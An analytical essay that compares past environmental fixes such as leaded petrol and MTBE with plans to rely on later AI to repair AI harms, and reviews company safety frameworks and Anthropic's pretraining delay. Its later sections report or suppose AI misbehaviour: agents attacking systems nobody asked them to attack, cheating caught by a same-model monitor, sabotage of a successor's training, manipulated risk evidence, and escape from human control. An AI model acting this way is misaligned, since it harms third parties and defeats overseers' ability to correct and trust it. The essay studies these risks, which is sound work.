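The clearest successes are the Montreal Protocol on ozone and the sulphur cuts at power stations and smelters. In both cases, scientists could measure the harm and governments cut the pollutant at its source. The damage built up slowly enough to leave time for correction, and a public body could require further corrections. The parties to the protocol extended it to cover HFCs, and Canadian governments repeatedly lowered Inco's emissions limit.

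Most of the repairs with worse results lacked at least one of these conditions. The Superstack did not address the source of the pollution. GenX had no international body to restrict it. Carbon removal may lack enough time. Markusson's *Beyond doing both* warns that if removal falls short, societies could be locked into high emissions.

The time available for a repair was often a matter of luck. The atmosphere eventually destroys CFCs, but Midgley did not choose them for that reason. American spent nuclear fuel is an exception to the pattern. The repository never opened and nobody could force the government to build it, yet the fuel has done little harm. Containing a danger can make up for a late remedy, at least while someone maintains the containers.

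These conditions come from a few cases whose results were already known, and almost any set that small will fit some pattern. A fairer test needs a case from outside the set and some idea of which cases the set leaves out.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

People write books about repairs that poisoned a river, but seldom about a valve that stopped a leak in 1962 and has worked ever since. Suppose engineers make 1,000 repairs and 50 of them do serious harm. If historians write about 60% of the harmful repairs and 2% of the rest, readers will find 30 harmful repairs and 19 others. They might conclude that 61% of repairs do serious harm, when the true figure is 5%.

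The record can also overstate success. Anyone who counted successful repairs in 1970 would have included CFCs, and some repairs that look successful today may be doing damage that nobody has looked for. We can use these cases to study how repairs go wrong, but not to estimate the failure rate.

### Lead in petrol

The removal of lead from petrol is a useful comparison because both the lead and the additive that replaced it were repairs. In the early 1920s, General Motors had an engine that "knocked" because the fuel ignited too soon. Midgley, who later proposed CFCs, found that tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking.

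In *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee recount that the US Surgeon General asked in 1922 whether the company had considered public health. Midgley replied that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". At a 1925 conference, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead poisoning would spread so gradually that leaded petrol would be nearly universal before anyone noticed. Governments took another 50 to 70 years to phase out leaded petrol.

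*Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* (2026) puts American petrol use in 1970 at 89 billion gallons, with about 2.2 grams of lead in each. That is almost a kilogram of lead for each of the country's 203 million people. In the late 1970s, nearly 80% of young American children had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. American health officials now intervene at 3.5 micrograms per decilitre.

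Lead exposure fell quickly as countries removed lead from petrol. The University of Utah's *Banning lead in gas worked. The proof is in our hair* reports that lead in archived hair samples fell from as much as 100 parts per million to 10 by 1990 and less than 1 in 2024, even though Americans were burning more petrol. Utah's big lead smelters had also closed by the early 1970s, so the hair samples alone cannot show how much of the drop came from the change in petrol. That change was very likely a cause, though, because *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, found that average blood lead fell along with lead in petrol in every country with suitable data.

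Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol, in July 2021. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) cites an estimate that the ban prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. UNEP led the campaign and the figure is rough, but even a much smaller number would make the ban one of the most successful repairs of industrial damage.

Lead fits the pattern fairly well. Doctors could measure it in blood, governments removed it at the source, and regulators had the power to enforce the change. This corrected the pollution but not the injuries, because lead's effects on a child's brain are mostly permanent. The long delay had little to do with measurement. Needleman and Gee report that for several decades the industry, or scientists it paid, did almost all the research.

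### The additive that replaced lead

Refiners still needed something to prevent knocking, and many chose methyl tert-butyl ether (MTBE). American companies began producing it commercially in 1979. Its use grew rapidly after Congress required petrol in the most polluted cities to contain more oxygen, which helps fuel burn more completely.

MTBE dissolves easily in water, travels about as fast as groundwater and breaks down very slowly in it. Some people can taste or smell it at 5 micrograms per litre. Santa Monica, California, found MTBE in a well in late 1995 and lost 71% of its local water supply, according to *MTBE in petrol as a substitute for lead* (Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës, 2001). In Maine, petrol from a single car accident contaminated more than 20 household wells.

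Most contamination was milder. EPA's *Achieving Clean Air and Clean Water* (1999) reported detectable MTBE in 5–10% of community water supplies in areas that used a lot of it. The reported concentrations were mostly well below levels that would worry health officials, though water that smells of solvent is of little use even if it is safe to drink.

The benefits were small by comparison. A California study that Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës describe valued the improvement in air quality at $14–78 million a year and put the cost of treating water at $340 million to $1.48 billion. The study may have overestimated the treatment cost because it assumed an expensive carbon filter. It also found that petrol without MTBE or other oxygen-rich additives could meet the same air quality goals at the lowest cost, although the EPA's panel was less sure that every such blend could.

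This harm was foreseeable. By 1960, textbooks taught that bacteria have trouble breaking down ethers, the family that includes MTBE, and the industry knew that petrol tanks leak. Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës found no sign that anyone had put these facts together when MTBE came into use. Researchers published the first experimental warnings in 1990, but regulators did not take the problem seriously until 1996. According to the Congressional Research Service (2001), the EPA opposed measures to reduce MTBE until late 1998. California ordered a phase-out in March 1999, and ten other states then adopted limits or phase-outs.

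The legal scholar McGarity calls the removal of lead a striking success for environmental regulation and the spread of MTBE one of its most striking failures. The same agency had the power to act in both cases. The power to correct a new harm is not much help if the agency considers that harm acceptable for the sake of its last success. The EPA's panel recommended that the agency assess any major new additive's effects on air, soil and water together before companies introduce it.

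Replacing the lead in petrol with MTBE was still far better than keeping it, and Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës agree. A bad taste in some drinking water is a far smaller harm than damage to children's brains. But regulators could have gained the benefit and avoided most of the new harm if someone had asked what would happen when a tank leaked.

### Alleged false alarms

People acted too late on both lead and MTBE. The European Environment Agency, which advises the EU, published a well-known collection of such cases in 2001, *Late lessons from early warnings*. According to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the collection's editors asked each contributor when the first credible warning came. But they included only warnings that proved right, so the collection could not show how many others were mistaken. The editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution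 but received none they considered suitable.

A second volume was meant to fill the gap. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to compile 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. (This is Steffen Foss Hansen, not the climate scientist.) They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk was absent. For that evidence, they relied on international scientific panels where possible, then national ones, then journal articles.

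| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Action against one risk could create another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

Acid rain and ozone loss were both on the critics' list, and Hansen and Tickner judged both to be real risks. This is strong evidence that critics sometimes dismiss alarms too quickly, but weaker evidence that false alarms are rare, because 32 cases are uncertain. If all 32 turned out to be false alarms, the share of false alarms would rise from 5% to 41%. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

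The count leaves out some of what critics worry about. Fear of the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine led British parents to refuse it, but the count excludes this case because regulators never restricted the vaccine. It also excludes rules that respond to a real risk but cost more than they save.

The critics' best point is that too much caution can delay remedies. John Graham, who has written widely on risk regulation, argues that precaution stopped the United States from building nuclear plants after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and left it dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that orders for plants had already collapsed for economic reasons. They are probably right about the cause, but coal smoke still killed people whom more reactors would have spared. American reluctance to let companies irradiate food to kill germs, one of the four cases Hansen and Tickner count as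 false alarms, also delayed a remedy.

Another of the four, the American swine flu programme of 1976, shows the opposite danger. The government feared a deadly epidemic and set out to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people were vaccinated, the epidemic never came, and the programme caused some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the threat was clearer. Waiting could have led to many deaths if the flu had spread, so this was a hard choice even in hindsight. Still, urgent remedies need as much scrutiny as the dangers they are supposed to prevent.

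### How far AI differs

A scrubber can only remove sulphur, but an AI system can search for the scrubber's side effects before anyone builds it. AI might prevent mistakes like MTBE, where the relevant facts were all available but were known to different specialists. AI that can settle famous open problems in mathematics could very probably have connected those facts.

AI would have helped less in many of the other cases. Henderson foresaw what lead would do, the EPA recorded its concerns about GenX, and governments knew that HFCs would warm the climate. They lacked the power or the will to act on a warning. The same is true of methane leaks, where most alerts still go unanswered. With CFCs, people didn't know enough about the stratosphere. A good AI might have asked where the gas would go, but someone would still have had to take the measurements.

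AI also works much faster than people, which helps when a remedy is overdue, as with food poisoning or heat deaths. Speed is dangerous when harm takes years to appear, because AI can't speed up the processes that reveal it, such as the flow of groundwater or the growth of children. Suppose the harm from a type of chemical takes ten years to appear. If companies introduce one such chemical a year, about ten will be in use before anyone learns that the first is harmful. If AI helps them introduce ten a year, about a hundred will be in use by then. Better predictions of harm could offset this, but only if they improve as quickly as the rate of new products rises.

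The greatest difference between AI and earlier fixes is that AI may share the faults it is supposed to repair. When an engineer measures how much sulphur limestone has removed, the limestone can't deliberately distort the result. When developers use AI to align other AI, the system that may be dangerous, the one that proposes the repair and the one that checks it can all be versions of the same model. In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, the monitor that looked for cheating ran on the same model as the agents.

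Leaded petrol is a partial precedent. General Motors paid a government bureau to test tetraethyl lead on animals, and the bureau had to submit its drafts to the company selling the additive for "comments, criticism and approval". Its report found no danger to the public. The consensus began to change in the 1960s, when scientists outside the industry showed that people carried hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution. They could show this because they understood the chemistry as well as the company did. People checking a much more capable AI may not understand its work that well. The problem is smaller when AI is used against pollution, because a satellite can confirm that a leak has stopped even if the AI is flawed.

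## What a safety case that relies on later AI repair must show

A developer who expects later AI to repair the harms of today's systems could write that expectation into a safety case and let outsiders check it. No leading AI company seems to have published a safety case that states this expectation. It appears instead in essays, interviews and general plans, which nobody has to approve before the company builds its next model.

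### What companies and governments have published

OpenAI deals with reversibility most directly. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles the worst risks from its models, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation of that work. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A harm is irremediable if nobody could feasibly remedy it after it happened.

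A slow harm that people could feasibly remedy therefore gets less attention. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, which it calls "potentially irremediable". In 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion, the ability to manipulate what people believe, because it said persuasion did not fit the criteria. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead restrict political uses through its terms of service and watch for violations after release.

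The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, partly defends OpenAI's test, since the ability to deal with a harm after it starts is a good reason to leave that harm out of the framework. But he thinks mass persuasion could prove impossible to stop once it begins. A feasible remedy can also come late. Ozone loss from CFCs would probably have failed the test, because it was slow and people could remedy it by stopping CFC production. Yet governments took 13 years after the first warning to agree even to cut CFCs.

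OpenAI does not count on later repair for the capabilities it does track. It requires safeguards before releasing a model that reaches a "High" threshold. At a "Critical" threshold, it halts development until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough. However, it may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do this, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

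Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their AI systems will not commit sabotage that irreversibly makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, an AI used inside a company might tamper with the training of its successor. Anthropic also warns that AI may soon do much of the research behind risk assessments, and says analysts should then consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence. A company that accepted this warning could not simply assume that later AI would repair the harm.

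Anthropic has weakened its promise to pause, though. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company at first committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026 it has presented the strictest measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

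Anthropic's risk reports mostly describe protections that already exist. In February 2026 it based its assessment on its models' capabilities and the measures it had in place. A later report on Claude Mythos Preview found the risk very low but said Anthropic would have to speed up its work on protections to keep risks low. Anthropic also promised later repair when it said it saw "an achievable path to significant improvement" on the alignment failures it had found, but the finding of very low risk does not seem to depend on that promise.

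The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, with a margin for safeguards that work less well than expected. It also treats difficulty of reversal as one sign of a systemic risk. Britain's AI Security Institute has helped write several safety case sketches, including one from 2025 on how a developer might argue that an AI doing safety research is honest. Plans for later repair depend on this kind of system, but the sketch leaves several research problems open.

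The companies are more hopeful in their general strategies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI systems are "likely to be among our best tools" for defending against careless or malicious AI. The forecaster Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research "nebulous". American nuclear regulators at least put their confidence in a future waste repository into formal findings, which opponents could challenge in court.

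### Five claims and the evidence for them

A safety case that relied on later repair by AI would have to support five claims:

1. People will notice the harm.
2. They will notice it while it is still reversible.
3. An AI that can repair it will exist by then and be trustworthy.
4. Someone will pay for the repair and carry it out.
5. The side effects of the repair will be smaller than the harm.

A developer can test whether staff would notice a harm by planting faults. One team secretly sabotages some code or switches off a safeguard, and the developer measures how long everyone else takes to find out. The slowest discoveries matter most. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Even if nobody exploited the gap, a safety case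 that assumed staff would notice such gaps within a week would have been wrong by a factor of almost 50. Planting faults tests only for the kinds of fault that somebody has thought of.

Anthropic says that sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed to be irreversible. This is reasonable for tampering inside a company, where staff can go back to an older model once they discover the problem. But some harms are irreversible even if people notice them at once. Nobody can reliably retrieve every copy of a stolen model or recall a virus that is already spreading.

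For harms that people can reverse, the developer should rehearse the repair and time it. Suppose a harm becomes permanent after 30 days, staff need 20 days to notice it, and the repair takes 15. Even if every step worked, the repair would finish on day 35, five days too late.

The time available for repair may also shrink as AI improves. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including some of the AI company Hugging Face's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast, but it shows why a successful repair this year is weak evidence that the same fault could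 be repaired in a more capable system.

Evidence is growing that the repairing AI will exist. Claude has already reduced several alignment failures for which researchers had tests, although Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". In a stronger trial, one group would train a fault into a model without saying what it was, and the repairing AI would have to find and remove it. People would then check the result with tools that did not depend on the same model.

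The developer would also have to show that the repairing AI would arrive before it was needed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Faster progress could bring both the repair and the danger sooner. If only a more capable AI could repair the dangerous one, the developer would first have to show that the more capable AI was safe.

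Signed contracts, reserved money and legal authority would be good evidence that someone will carry out the repair. Liability also helps, and Amodei argues that companies should be liable for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Both Amodei and Mowshowitz think liability is not enough by itself. One reason is that a company can't pay out more than it has. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, the most any company ever has, and the attack Amodei describes could do several times that much damage. Even a repair that somebody has paid for may need thousands of organisations to install it, and most owners of leaking gas wells have not acted on free warnings.

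The easiest way to measure side effects is to run a small trial and leave some places untreated, as biologists did on Alaska's beaches. An AI that repairs security flaws in hospital computers needs access to those computers, so it could shut them down if it were faulty or hijacked. The developer could install it in a few hospitals first and compare them with similar hospitals without it.

The first four claims must all hold for the repair to work. If each has a 95% chance of holding, given that the ones before it do, the repair has about an 81% chance of working. If each has an 80% chance, the figure drops to 41%. A developer could therefore be fairly confident in every claim even though the repair will probably fail.

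### What happens if developers relax

An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows what that difference could cost. Suppose an AI system might cause a harm that does 5 units of damage while people wait for a repair. If the repair fails, the harm does another 100. If the repair works, its side effects cost 5. With *p* as the chance that the repair works, the expected loss once the harm occurs is:

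5 + (1 – *p*) × 100 + *p* × 5

Without any repair, the loss is 105. If careful developers face a 20% chance of harm, their expected loss is 0.2 × 105 = 21.

Now suppose they believe in a repair with an 80% chance of working. They test less and release sooner, and the chance of harm rises to 40%.

| | Chance of harm | Loss if harm occurs | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair, developers careful | 20% | 105 | 21 |
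| Developers relax, repair works 80% of the time | 40% | 29 | 11.6 |
| Developers relax, repair works 40% of the time | 40% | 67 | 26.8 |
| Developers stay careful, repair works 40% of the time | 20% | 67 | 13.4 |

The developers expect a loss of 11.6 and think they have made everyone safer. If the true chance that the repair works is 40%, the expected loss is 26.8, which is worse than the 21 expected with no repair. If they had stayed careful, the same unreliable repair would have cut the expected loss to 13.4.

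Because relaxing doubles the chance of harm, the repair has to at least halve the loss, which here requires a 55% chance of working. The calculation leaves out what people gain from having the AI sooner. If that gain were worth more than 5.8 units, going ahead could be the right choice even with the bad repair. But the developers would have to make that argument openly, and it is different from arguing that the repair makes the system safe.

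### Problems that cannot wait for superintelligence

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) dispute some people's expectation that if developers align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, it will solve all our other problems. They argue that it could solve some of them but not all.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" suggests that AI could fit a century of technological progress into a decade or less, while people and institutions would speed up much less. It illustrates this by imagining the last century running ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project would have dropped its first bomb three months after it began, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who helped negotiate the end of the real crisis, thought a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier choice. Superintelligent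 advisers could help, but people would still need time to understand and agree to their proposals.

On this view, people can leave a problem to aligned superintelligence only if the problem will not arrive first and can still be solved later. A difficult question in mathematics passes this test because delay does little harm. New weapons may fail it, because AI could make them possible before anyone has aligned a superintelligence.

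Agreements to share power also need to come early. People accept fair rules more readily while they don't know who will hold the most power, and whoever controls a superintelligence may see no reason to agree to them later. Institutions normally take years to reform, so that work needs to start early too. Early decisions about new questions, such as who owns resources in space, can set precedents that are hard to undo.

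MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building AI tools now to improve decision-making, and removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI. Their test is useful even if progress is much slower than they expect. Lead poisoning from petrol would have failed it, because many of the children's injuries became permanent while people waited for a remedy.

A safety case also can't leave alignment to later AI repair. No aligned superintelligence will exist to align the first one, so people have to do that work beforehand, with whatever help they can get from weaker AI.

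### The case for going ahead

Waiting for a complete safety case would also lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI eventually prevented one death in ten, each year of delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths.

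That is an enormous loss, but the risk of not delaying is enormous too. With more than 8 billion people alive, a year's delay that lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.1 percentage points would save more than 8 million lives in expectation. People should accept the delay if they think the danger is substantial and a year of work would reduce it noticeably, but not if they think the year would achieve nothing.

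A pause might also never end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that investors would lose interest and progress would be hard to restart, so billions of people would die of causes that superintelligence could have prevented. This is a serious objection to an indefinite halt, but a weak one to a delay of a few months with a stated purpose.

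Supporters of going ahead can add that nobody has ever made a technology safe wholly in advance. Engineers made aircraft safer by studying crashes, and they couldn't have learned the same lessons if no aircraft had flown. Amodei similarly thinks an AI slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of that time. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of such lessons.

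This supports building some AI before we have all the answers, but Amodei himself wants an extra year or two to learn from such models before AI reaches critical levels of capability. Investigators can also study the wreck after a plane crash, but an AI that had escaped human control might prevent an investigation.

### Deadlines, reserves and stopping rules

A developer who goes ahead before a repair is ready can still limit the harm if the repair comes late. The safety case should name the repair, the date by which it must work and the test it must pass. Someone other than the developer should decide whether to move the date. Otherwise it may keep slipping, as the deadline for the American nuclear waste repository did.

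The developer should also set aside the means to carry out the repair. As with mining bonds, an outsider should hold the money and require more from the developer when the expected cost rises. But money may not buy enough computing power or experienced researchers in an emergency, so the developer should reserve those as well.

Staged release limits harm while people look for it. The developer could first give a model to a few hundred users, without letting it act on other computer systems, and widen access only if nothing goes wrong. Each stage has to last long enough for the harm to appear. A two-week stage might reveal that a model deletes files, but not that it slowly makes its users worse at their jobs.

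Finally, the developer should stop if the repair misses its deadline. This is the hardest safeguard to keep. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that a rule based on safety cases would stop anyone. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Westover expects companies under pressure to submit confusing arguments, get approval and carry on. Stopping only when a case fails also leaves no margin if stopping works less well than expected. Westover would instead limit AI research immediately, for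 instance by barring companies from using models less than six months old for that research.

The objection is even stronger against a case that relies on AI nobody has built yet. If a company had to stop whenever it couldn't make a convincing case, the lack of a known method would lead to caution. But Westover predicts that companies will keep going by default, and the allowances OpenAI and Anthropic have both made for their competitors give some reason to believe this.

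### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

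Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues, and the company can apply the results when training begins in January.

A delay can still be useful if the company spends the time on safety. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from making its models more capable to projects such as alignment. Six weeks of work by all of them would add more than 11 person-years to those projects. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that companies should use extra time to put "serious preventative controls" in place.

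Anthropic also announced that it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Companies would continue their research with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates are similar, but both sets of estimates rely on a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so their agreement adds little evidence.

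Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses a 14-day wait as hopelessly inadequate, and it is far shorter than the year or two that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. But it lets Anthropic practise a procedure it could later extend, and it gives testers two weeks to find problems before the model helps to build its successor.

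The training delay puts some of the safety work before the danger instead of relying on later repair. Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic will judge that progress itself, although METR staff now have employee-like access to the company and can report what they find. Investors do not seem to have minded the delay, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement.
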